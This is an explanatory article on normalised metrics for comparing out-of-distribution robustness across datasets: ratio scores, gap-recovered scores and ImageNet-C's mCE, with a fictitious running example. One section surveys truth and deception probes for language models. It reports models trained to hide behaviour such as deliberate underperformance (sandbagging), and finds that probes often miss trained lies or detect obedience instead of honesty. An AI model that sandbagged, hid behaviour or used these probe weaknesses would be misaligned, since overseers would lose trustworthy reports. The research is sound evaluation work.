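# Normalised metrics for comparing out-of-distribution robustness across datasets

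## Why raw accuracies on different datasets cannot be compared

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the animal in them. Standard theory assumes that these examples and future inputs come from the same fixed probability distribution over inputs and labels, but future inputs often come from a different one. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how well models will perform after a shift, writes this condition as $P^{te}(X,Y) \neq P^{tr}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label, and $P^{te}$ and $P^{tr}$ are the test and training distributions.

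Such a model has two accuracies. Its in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data, meaning examples that it did not train on but that come from the same distribution as the training data. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on data from a different distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, measured both on images of lymph-node tissue. Their models learned to spot tumours from 302,436 small image patches supplied by three Dutch hospitals. On held-out patches from those hospitals the models averaged 93.2%, and on patches from a hospital absent from the training data 70.3%. The same thing happens with the filters that guard language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a detector of malicious prompts that scored 0.997 on held-out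 prompts from familiar sources and 0.912 on datasets wholly left out of training. (The score there is the probability that a random malicious prompt ranks above a random harmless one.)

The tumour models were trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, which chooses the parameters that give the smallest average loss on the training examples. ERM does not account for a shift, and researchers have proposed many methods that do. CORAL penalises differences between training sources in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier changes from source to source. Group DRO minimises the loss on the source or group where it is highest. Koh and colleagues ran all three methods and found that they generally failed to improve on ERM, with one clear exception among the ten datasets.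 *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reported more encouraging results. It compared 19 methods by training over 85,000 models, and found that pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) often gave large gains, although the best method changed from one dataset to the next.

That inconsistency makes comparison across datasets necessary. If one method is most accurate on hospital data and another on wildlife camera data, anyone who wants a general recommendation has to combine the results, and the obvious way is to average the accuracies.

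Datasets also differ in the kind of shift they contain. Koh and colleagues write the data as a mixture of domains, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution for one hospital, camera or group of people and $q_d$ is its share of the data. With unseen domains, the test data come from domains that are absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. With a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training and only the shares change. A toxicity filter trained on many online comments about every demographic group can still do badly on comments about some of those groups. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model that flags innocuous comments because they mention Black people.

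A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps to predict the label in the training data but does not hold in the test data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which this pattern is fully known. They took images of handwritten digits, labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and 5–9 as 1, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. Since colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, a model trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) relied on colour. It scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, where random guessing would have scored 50%.

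### What a score of 70% can mean

Several published results lie near 70%, and they are achievements of quite different sizes.

The easiest difference to see is the accuracy that guessing achieves. The tumour task has two classes in equal numbers, so guessing scores 50%. A model that knew the answer for 40% of the patches and guessed the rest would score 70%, about what the models managed at the new hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a slightly lower accuracy, 67.5%, for ERM on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes. Guessing among 65 classes scores about 1.5%, so nearly all of that 67.5% comes from recognising the objects. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, contains seven datasets with between 2 and 345 classes, so uniform guessing scores between 0.3% and 50%. Class counts vary among newer benchmarks too, with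 *LAION-C* (2025) using 16 and comparable image benchmarks typically using 200 to 1,000.

Dividing 100% by the number of classes gives the right chance level only when the classes are about equally common. The wildlife photographs in WILDS fall into 182 classes, but about 34% of them are labelled "empty" because no animal was there when the camera fired. Always answering "empty" would be right about a third of the time over the whole dataset, compared with about half a percent for uniform guessing. A model can also score below chance if it has learned a correlation that reverses in the test data, as the 17.1% on Colored MNIST shows.

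The highest achievable accuracy on a dataset may also be below 100%. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that recognised every digit from its shape would score 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues obtained 66.9% with IRM, which is about 33 points below 100% but only about eight points below the best possible score for a model that ignores colour. The error caused by the flipped labels is called irreducible error, because no model can remove it with the information it is allowed to use.

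In real datasets, much of this noise comes from wrong labels. Some of the ecologists who labelled the wildlife photographs gave every frame in a burst the same animal's name, even frames the animal had already left. Koh and colleagues say that this noise "imposes a natural ceiling on model performance". The amount of noise varies a great deal, even between closely related test sets. ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs, and researchers have derived many further test sets from it, some of them specifically to test robustness. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates label-error rates in these derived sets by checking images on which two dissimilar models agree, and finds them to be 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's. Selecting images that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. *Hard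 or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human checks put the share of wrong labels in one benchmark built this way at 36%, so a classifier that named every object correctly would score only about 64% there.

Even with clean labels and equal numbers of classes, some test data are harder to classify than others, including for a model trained only on the same kind of data. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads, which is harder where the crop grows densely. A model tested on a densely planted region will do poorly whether or not its training data came from that region. Subtracting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy would then wrongly count the difficulty caused by dense planting as an effect of the shift.

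DomainNet, a dataset introduced in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018), contains the same 345 classes of object in six styles, so it allows a comparison between styles with almost everything else held fixed. Two of the styles are infographics and quick drawings by players of an online game. Models trained on the other five styles, without any adaptation, had nearly the same raw accuracy on both, 13.0% on infographics and 13.3% on quick drawings. Peng and colleagues also trained networks on labelled images from the target style itself. One of these, a ResNet-101, reached 34.5% on infographics and 66.8% on quick drawings, and two other architectures gave similar results. The models trained on other styles therefore achieved more than a third of the ResNet-101's accuracy on infographics, but only a fifth of it on quick drawings. Most of the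 errors on quick drawings come from the shift, whereas infographics are hard for these networks even when they are trained on them.

The remaining difference is the metric. Accuracy counts every test example equally. Macro F1, which Koh and colleagues use for the wildlife photographs, is an average of per-species scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Each species' score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that species that are right) and recall (the share of that species' photographs that the model identifies correctly). On the same test photographs, the same ERM models have an accuracy of 71.6% and a macro F1 of 31.0. The choice of metric can also change which method appears better. Group DRO's accuracy is higher than ERM's, at 72.7%, a difference well within the variation between training runs, but its macro F1 is clearly lower,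 at 23.9.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any subpopulation, is harsher still. On the toxic-comment data in WILDS, ERM has an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, the exception to the generally poor results of robust methods. The model is therefore at least 70.0% accurate on every group the benchmark distinguishes. The 70.3% for tumours is an average over patches, so accuracy on some groups of patches could be lower.

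Averaging raw scores over datasets ignores these differences. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a mean of 67.0 for ERM over the seven DomainBed datasets, with scores of 98.0 on rotated digits, 52.0 on their version of Colored MNIST and 41.2 on DomainNet. The 41.2 is the lowest of the seven but more than a hundred times the chance level. The 52.0 is close to what guessing would give, but it is the mean of about 73 on each of two test environments and 10 on a third, where the colours reverse. A raw mean also gives most influence to the dataset on which the methods' scores differ most. Group DRO's mean is about 1.4 points below ERM's in the same results, and DomainNet alone accounts for three quarters of that gap.

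### Floor, ceiling and oracle

One remedy is to set a floor and a ceiling for each dataset. The floor is the accuracy that counts as zero, which may be chance, the accuracy of an untrained model, or the accuracy of ERM if the question is how much a robust method adds to ordinary training. The ceiling is the accuracy that counts as full marks, usually well below 100%. Researchers then either divide a method's OOD accuracy by the ceiling or divide its gain over the floor by the gap between floor and ceiling.

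The ceiling is often the accuracy of an oracle, a model trained with labelled data from the test distribution. The networks that Peng and colleagues trained directly on infographics and on quick drawings are examples. An oracle serves only as a reference, because it has trained on data that the methods being compared must do without. Its accuracy indicates roughly how well a given kind of network can do on the test data without the shift, but with the same label noise and intrinsic difficulty. Koh and colleagues made a modest version of this check for the tumour data by moving one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which is good evidence that the shift caused much of the drop, rather than some peculiar difficulty of that hospital's tissue. The ceiling depends on choices about how much test-distribution data to give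 an oracle and what to do when there is too little to train one.

The literature also uses "oracle" for a way of choosing among models trained with different settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. In "oracle model selection", the researcher chooses the model that does best on validation data from the test distribution, though the models themselves still learn only from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each method 20 evaluations on such data and state that they do not consider the result valid benchmarking. Oracle selection raises IRM's mean accuracy on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2% with no change to the method. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the difference between results with and without oracle selection as a measure of leaked test information, and recommends using several test domains at once, which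 are harder to fit by selection than a single one.

An oracle's score is the reference against which methods are measured, whereas oracle model selection gives one of those methods illicit help. Arjovsky and colleagues use "oracle" in another sense, for an ERM model that sees the Colored MNIST images in greyscale. It reaches 73.0% on the test environment without training on test data. A model that did train on test data could learn that the link between colour and label had reversed, and score 90% from colour alone.

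### A running example

The following numbers are fictitious. Dataset A has ten balanced classes and dataset B has two, and all scores are OOD accuracies in per cent. We compare two robust methods, M1 and M2, and also include ERM and an oracle for each dataset.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 | 50 | – |
| ERM | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| M1 | 75 | 68 | 71.5 |
| M2 | 66 | 74 | 70.0 |
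| Oracle | 90 | 80 | – |

M1 is better on A and M2 is better on B. On the raw means, 71.5 against 70.0, M1 leads.

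## Dividing by the ceiling

The simplest way to use a ceiling is to divide by it. If a method's OOD accuracy on dataset $d$ is $A_d$ and the dataset's ceiling is $C_d$, the method's ratio score is

$$r_d = \frac{A_d}{C_d}.$$

A method with a ratio score of 1 matches the reference, and one with a score of 0.8 gets four fifths as many answers right. On DomainNet, with the ResNet-101 results as ceilings, the models trained on other styles have ratio scores of 0.38 on infographics and 0.20 on quick drawings, although their raw accuracies on the two are almost equal.

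In the running example the ceilings are the oracle's accuracies, 90 on dataset A and 80 on dataset B.

| Ratio score | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.111 | 0.625 | 0.368 |
| ERM | 0.667 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| M1 | 0.833 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| M2 | 0.733 | 0.925 | 0.829 |

M1 still leads, though more narrowly. A point of accuracy counted equally on both datasets in the raw mean, but is now worth 1/90 on A and 1/80 on B. M1's nine-point advantage on A becomes 0.100, and M2's six-point advantage on B becomes 0.075. M2 could overtake M1 only if the ceiling on A were more than one and a half times the ceiling on B. Since M2 scores 74 on B, the ceiling there should be at least 74, and the ceiling on A would then have to be above 100, so no plausible choice of ceilings would change the order.

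### Recovered accuracy in the truth-probe study

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used the ratio score, under the name "recovered accuracy", to investigate whether language models have a single internal representation of truth. If a model represents truth the same way across subjects, a detector built from statements about cities should also work on film reviews, and could reveal when the model says something it represents as false.

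The detectors in the study are linear probes. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, and a linear probe simply computes a weighted sum of them, $v^\top a$, where $a$ is the list of activations and $v$ the list of weights. Higher sums stand for "true". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define a common version that outputs a probability. They subtract the average activation over the training examples from each example's activations, call the result $\tilde h$, and fit

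$$p(\text{true} \mid \tilde h) = \sigma(w^\top \tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, which Poulis and colleagues call the truth direction. Training a probe changes only these weights, not the language model.

mishajw worked with Llama-2-13b-chat, a model with 40 layers, and used activations from ten of them, always at the last token of the text. Eight algorithms supplied the weights. One of the simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. Logistic regression fits the formula above to labelled examples. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without labels and looks for a direction along which contradictory answers to the same question get opposite scores. The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers. Eight contain questions with two possible answers, on matters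 such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. Five contain multiple-choice questions, and five contain very simple statements, for instance that a city is in a certain country or that one number is larger than another.

There was one probe for each combination of 8 algorithms, 18 training datasets and 10 layers, or 1,440 in total, and mishajw tested each probe on all 18 datasets. Each probe was trained on 400 questions and tested on up to 2,000 others. On most datasets, a probe counted as right when it scored the correct answer above the incorrect ones, so it didn't need a cut-off between "true" and "false". Two datasets did not group their statements by question, so for those mishajw used the cut-off that gave the best accuracy.

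The ceiling for each dataset, which mishajw calls its threshold, took three steps to set:

1. Train a probe with every algorithm and at every layer on the dataset's own training questions. This gives 80 probes.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation questions.
3. Measure that probe's accuracy on the test questions, and use the result as the ceiling.

The chosen probe is an oracle because it was trained on the same distribution as the test questions. mishajw chose it on one set of questions and measured it on another, since the best of 80 test scores would partly reflect luck. Its test accuracy is the ceiling, and any other probe's recovered accuracy is that probe's test accuracy divided by the ceiling. mishajw capped the result at 100%, so a probe trained on another distribution got no extra credit for beating the oracle.

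Probes at layer 9 or earlier did poorly. Of those at layer 13 or later, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best probe used difference-in-means at layer 21 and was trained on dbpedia_14, a dataset about the categories of encyclopaedia entries. It recovered 92.8% on average across all datasets, and probes that differed from it only in algorithm, layer or training dataset did nearly as well. mishajw took this as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model. The shortfall from 100% might mean that other features interfere with this notion, or that the model represents truth in several distinct but highly correlated ways.

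Most algorithms performed about equally well. The exception was linear discriminant analysis, a variant of difference-in-means that also accounts for how the activations vary together. It did better than difference-in-means on the dataset it was trained on but worse on the others, so it may have set some of the ceilings that its own probes fell well short of on unfamiliar data.

To find the best probe, mishajw compared the probes in pairs, using only datasets on which neither had trained, and chose the one that won the most comparisons. Ranking the probes by mean recovered accuracy would have included each probe's result on its own training dataset, where it naturally does well, and this advantage is larger on some datasets than on others. Suppose probes trained elsewhere recover only 60% on a dataset, while the probe trained on it recovers about 100%. That difference raises the probe's mean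 over 18 datasets by 0.4/18, or about two percentage points, which could easily decide the order among the leading probes. The pairwise comparisons used validation questions, and the published scores come from the test questions.

### What guessing scores

In the comments, a reader objected that a random probe would achieve 100% recovered accuracy, and asked whether the metric favoured ineffective probes. The objection would hold if each probe's accuracy were divided by that of the same kind of probe trained on the evaluation dataset. On a two-answer dataset, both random probes would score about 50%, giving a ratio of 100%. mishajw replied that each dataset has a single threshold, the best accuracy across all the algorithms. A random probe is therefore compared with the best probe for that dataset, and would probably do badly.

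This answers the reader's objection as stated, but a related problem remains. If guessing scores $g$ and the ceiling is $C$, a guesser's ratio score is $g/C$, which can be high even when $C$ comes from the best probe available. The figures for a two-answer dataset are as follows.

| Ceiling | Ratio score of guessing | Accuracy needed to recover 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.51 | 79.2 |
| 80 | 0.63 | 64.0 |
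| 62 | 0.81 | 49.6 |

With a ceiling of 62, a probe that has learned nothing recovers 81% of the accuracy and passes the 80% mark. A ceiling this low can occur when a dataset is hard for the language model itself, because a probe cannot extract an answer that the activations do not contain.

How much this affected the 2024 results depends on the ceilings, which mishajw checked and described as sensible but did not list in the write-up. The one known ceiling is 99.3%, for a dataset of statements about two cities at once. Probes did surprisingly well on that dataset, and mishajw had suspected that its ceiling was very low. The best probe's figure of 92.8% is also reliable, because guessing could produce it on two-answer questions only if the ceilings were around 54%, and probes trained on the simple statements are known to score close to 100% on them. The claim that 36% of the later-layer probes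 recovered more than 80% is less reliable, since a probe needs just over 64% accuracy to do this on a dataset with a ceiling of 80%.

Even 50% may underestimate what an uninformative probe scores. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, an analysis of CCS, reports that random probes have an accuracy above 50% and recommends them as the baseline. One reason may be that researchers often use labels to decide which end of a direction stands for "true", as mishajw did for the algorithms that otherwise use no labels. Reversing the sign of a random direction that happens to correlate with falsehood turns it into a weak detector of truth.

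The same problem appears in the running example, where guessing scores 0.111 on dataset A and 0.625 on dataset B. The usual remedy is to subtract chance, or another floor, from both the method's accuracy and the ceiling before dividing.

### Later results on truth and deception probes

The 2024 datasets differ in subject and format, but none contains lies that the model itself told. Several groups have since tested probes on such lies. Nearly all report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true or honest answer above a randomly chosen false or dishonest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank false or dishonest answers higher.

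Probes have transferred fairly well from one subject to another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, wrote or collected statements of five types, whose truth depends on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The same probes were close to chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, including the sycophantic lies. The activations therefore contained the information needed, so a low ceiling does not explain the poor transfer.

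The layer matters too, as it did for mishajw. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means they scored false negated statements above true ones nearly every time. Probes from the middle layers onwards transferred well to negated statements.

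Losses are larger when the reason for lying changes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on lies the model told because its instructions required them. With the most data and full access to the model's activations, the probes averaged 0.99 on further lies of that type and 0.67 on other types. For probes with access to internal activations, more training data improved results on the original type but usually made transfer slightly worse. This suggests that the probes were learning details specific to one type of lie.

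Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies that a model has learned through further training. They trained 13 models to hide some behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming at mathematics, and checked that the models' written reasoning showed knowledge of it. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, for which chance is again 0.5. For the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

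Some probes may have learned to detect obedience instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tried scored below chance. They then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on this test, and 0.976 at telling true answers from false ones when the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther. A probe can also score high by detecting something other than lying. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between subjects, so the ratio would be at least 1 whatever the ceiling. But every lie in its data came after the same role-play template, and every honest answer came after a short,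 direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as the paper acknowledges.

These results support a narrower conclusion than mishajw's. Probes often transfer between subjects, at least from suitable layers, but they often fail when the model has a different reason to say something false.

AUROC avoids one of the difficulties with accuracy, because chance is 0.5 on every dataset, regardless of how many possible answers there are or how common each one is. The ratio score can still make weak transfer look respectable. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. These probes had an AUROC of 0.606, against 0.869 for probes trained on sandbagging itself. The ratio score is 0.70, but guessing would score 0.58. On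 two datasets about insider trading, the role-play probes had AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.874 and the target-trained probes had 0.936 and 0.950, giving ratio scores of about 0.75 and 0.92.

Ceilings can be low with AUROC too. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to detect a model's factual mistakes. On two other question sets, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68–0.74 and 0.57–0.68. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the probe for Llama-3.2-3b reached only 0.687. If that were the ceiling, guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, would have a ratio score of 0.73. Bhandari and colleagues subtract 0.5 from both the result and the reference before expressing one as a percentage of the other.

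### Ratios of accuracy and ratios of error

An accuracy of $A$ corresponds to an error rate of $100 - A$, and comparing error rates is just as natural as comparing accuracies but can give a very different impression. Against a ceiling of 99, a method with an accuracy of 97 has a ratio score of 97/99, or 0.98, but it makes three errors per hundred answers where the reference makes one. The ratio score is probably what matters for labelling a photo collection, while someone who has to deal with the consequences of each error will care about the threefold difference.

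A method can be closer to the reference on one dataset by the ratio of accuracies and on another by the ratio of errors. Suppose the same method scores 54 on a second dataset, where the ceiling is 60. Its ratio score there is 0.90, lower than the 0.98 on the first dataset. But it makes 46 errors where the reference makes 40, or 1.15 times as many, which is a smaller multiple than on the first dataset.

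This affects rankings because dividing accuracies by the ceiling gives slightly more weight to datasets with low ceilings, while dividing errors by the reference's errors gives more weight to datasets with high ceilings. The latter weight grows very quickly as the ceiling approaches 100. If the oracle in the running example scored 98 on dataset B instead of 80, M1 would still have the better mean ratio score, 0.764 against 0.744, but M2 would have the better (lower) mean error ratio. M1 would make 2.5 times the oracle's errors on A and 16 times on B, an average of 9.25, while M2 would make 3.4 and 13 times as many, an average of 8.2. If the oracle made no errors, the error ratio would be undefined.

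A weak reference avoids these tiny denominators because it makes many errors. The best-known score of this kind comes from ImageNet-C, which tests how well image classifiers handle degraded images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this test. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. Networks being tested should not have been trained on these corruptions.

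Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

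The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a network that made no errors would score 0. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7, with individual values from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. A score can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but has an mCE of 104.4, largely because its value for JPEG compression is 134.

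Unlike the oracle in a ratio score, AlexNet is a baseline that newer networks should improve on, with its own score set at 100. Its errors on foggy images don't show how many of those images a better network could classify, and dividing by them only changes how much each corruption counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, every denominator would be the same and the mCE would be the plain average error rate. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both that average and the mCE, names the source of its AlexNet figures, and notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. Two mCE values are strictly comparable only if both the images and the AlexNet errors are the same.

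A network can also get a low mCE by being a better classifier in general. ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet. That is 55% as many errors, but on corrupted images it makes about 77% as many, so its advantage shrinks when the images get worse. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its corrupted error rates before dividing. By that measure, robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, and may even have declined.

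We can compute the same kind of score for the running example by replacing AlexNet with ERM, whose error rates are 40% on dataset A and 35% on dataset B.

| Errors divided by ERM's | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25/40 = 0.63 | 32/35 = 0.91 | 0.77 |
| M2 | 34/40 = 0.85 | 26/35 = 0.74 | 0.80 |

Lower is better, so M1 leads again. Its lead comes from dataset A, where it removes 15 of ERM's 40 errors per hundred images and M2 removes six. On dataset B, M2 removes nine of ERM's 35 errors per hundred and M1 removes only three.

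## Measuring the share of a gap that is recovered

Subtracting a floor from both the method's accuracy and the ceiling gives the gap-recovered score. If $A_d$ is a method's OOD accuracy on dataset $d$, $C_d$ the ceiling and $F_d$ the floor, the score is

$$g_d = \frac{A_d - F_d}{C_d - F_d}.$$

All three numbers must come from the same test data. A method scores 0 if it matches the floor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. It scores below 0 if it does worse than the floor, and above 1 if it does better than the ceiling. The ratio score is the special case in which the floor is zero.

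The subtraction makes the score independent of the metric's units and of its zero point. Suppose someone replaces every score $x$ on a dataset with $ax + b$, where $a \neq 0$. Then

$$\frac{(aA+b)-(aF+b)}{(aC+b)-(aF+b)} = \frac{a(A-F)}{a(C-F)} = \frac{A-F}{C-F},$$

$$\text{whereas}\quad \frac{aA+b}{aC+b} = \frac{A}{C}\quad\text{only if } b=0 \text{ or } A=C.$$

The ratio score is therefore unchanged by rescaling, such as a change from percentages to fractions, but it changes when the values are shifted by a constant. Converting an accuracy $A$ to an error rate, $100 - A$, rescales it by $-1$ and shifts it by 100, so ratios of accuracies and ratios of errors can give different answers about which dataset a method does better on. The gap-recovered score is the same whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. In the running example, with chance as the floor, M1's score on dataset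 B is $(68-50)/(80-50) = 0.60$ from accuracies and $(32-50)/(20-50) = 0.60$ from error rates.

The invariance holds only for transformations of the form $ax+b$. Researchers report the quality of language models, for example, as either a loss or a perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. If the floor has a loss of 3, the method 2 and the ceiling 1, the method has recovered half the gap. The corresponding perplexities are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the method has recovered 73% of the gap in perplexity.

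### The ranking reverses

The running example has two natural floors, chance and ERM.

| Floor | Method | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (10 and 50) | ERM | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| | M1 | 0.813 | 0.600 | 0.706 |
| | M2 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| ERM (60 and 65) | M1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| | M2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

M2 now leads with either floor, although M1 led on the raw means and on the mean ratio scores. The ranking changes because a point of accuracy on dataset $d$ adds $1/(C_d - F_d)$ to the score, which is more when the gap between floor and ceiling is narrow. With a chance floor, the gap is 80 points on A and 30 on B, so M1's nine-point advantage on A becomes 9/80, or 0.113, and M2's six-point advantage on B becomes 6/30, or 0.200. With an ERM floor, the gaps are 30 and 15 points, and the two advantages become 0.30 and 0.40.

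As with the ratio score, M2 can lead only if the gap on A is more than one and a half times the gap on B. With a floor of zero, the gaps were 90 and 80 points. A chance floor takes 10 points off the gap on A and 50 off the gap on B, leaving 80 and 30.

The choice of floor does not change how methods rank on a single dataset, because every method has the same floor subtracted from its score and the result divided by the same gap. It can change the ranking only when scores are averaged over datasets, and only by changing the widths of the gaps, which determine how much weight each dataset gets.

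Whether M2 should rank above M1 depends on the purpose. Six points on B are a fifth of the possible gain over guessing, which is a good reason to prefer M2 as a general method. But someone labelling equal numbers of images like those in A and B would still get more right with M1.

### What the floor makes the score mean

With chance as the floor, the score measures how much of the attainable improvement over guessing a method achieves, including improvement from ordinary training. ERM already scores 0.563 on this scale, so most of M1's 0.706 comes from ordinary training. With ERM as the floor, the score measures how much of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle the robust method closes, and M1's mean is 0.35. "Recovers 71% of the gap" and "recovers 35% of the gap" are both correct descriptions of M1, so a reader needs to know the floor to interpret either one.

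Pretrained language models need a different floor, because they can answer many questions before any training on the task. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied whether a model can learn from easy questions to answer hard ones. The question matters because correct labels for hard questions are expensive and sometimes unobtainable. Their floor is the zero-shot model, which receives each test question without any training or worked examples. Their ceiling is the same model trained on hard questions. They call the score Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

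$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

The three terms are accuracies on hard test questions after training on easy questions, without training on any questions, and after training on hard questions. A score of 100% means that training on easy questions improves accuracy as much as training on hard ones, and 0% means that it does not improve accuracy at all.

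Hase and colleagues used four datasets. ARC contains science questions for American schoolchildren, and their selection from MMLU contains high-school and college questions in science and mathematics. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8k contains arithmetic word problems. The researchers separated easy questions from hard ones mainly by human measures, such as school grade, an expert's difficulty rating or the number of reasoning steps. In MMLU, for example, high-school questions were easy and college questions were hard. Most results are for Llama-2-70b, with further tests on smaller Llama-2 models, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b. "Training" usually meant putting eight or ten solved questions in the prompt, but they also trained linear classifiers on the model's activations and fine-tuned the model on 160 questions.

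In the six main comparisons, Llama-2-70b with solved questions in the prompt recovered an estimated 96–100% of the gap for three measures of difficulty on ARC, 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8k and 72% on StrategyQA. The share recovered (SGR) was lower when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

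Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for ARC by school grade is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 points, but the interval is plus or minus 59 points for MMLU and 93 for StrategyQA. Those two datasets had only 603 and 427 hard test questions, too few to measure a modest gap precisely. The StrategyQA result on hard questions is compatible with no recovery. When Hase and colleagues tested on questions of every difficulty, the interval narrowed to 87% plus or minus 32 points, which is better evidence that easy examples help, though not specifically on hard questions.

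Their accuracies for Llama-2-70b on the full range of questions show the effect that using chance as the floor would have had. The last column below gives the score the zero-shot model would get if the floor were chance and the ceiling were the model's accuracy with randomly chosen solved questions in its prompt.

| Dataset | Guessing | Zero-shot | With solved questions | Zero-shot model's score |
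|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25.0 | 85.9 | 91.8 | 0.91 |
| MMLU selection | 25.0 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 0.73 |
| StrategyQA | 53.9 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 0.45 |
| GSM8k | 0.0 | 4.8 | 56.2 | 0.09 |

For StrategyQA, "guessing" means always giving the more common answer. A set of training questions that taught the model nothing would appear to recover 91% of the gap on ARC and 9% on GSM8k. With the zero-shot floor, both figures would be zero.

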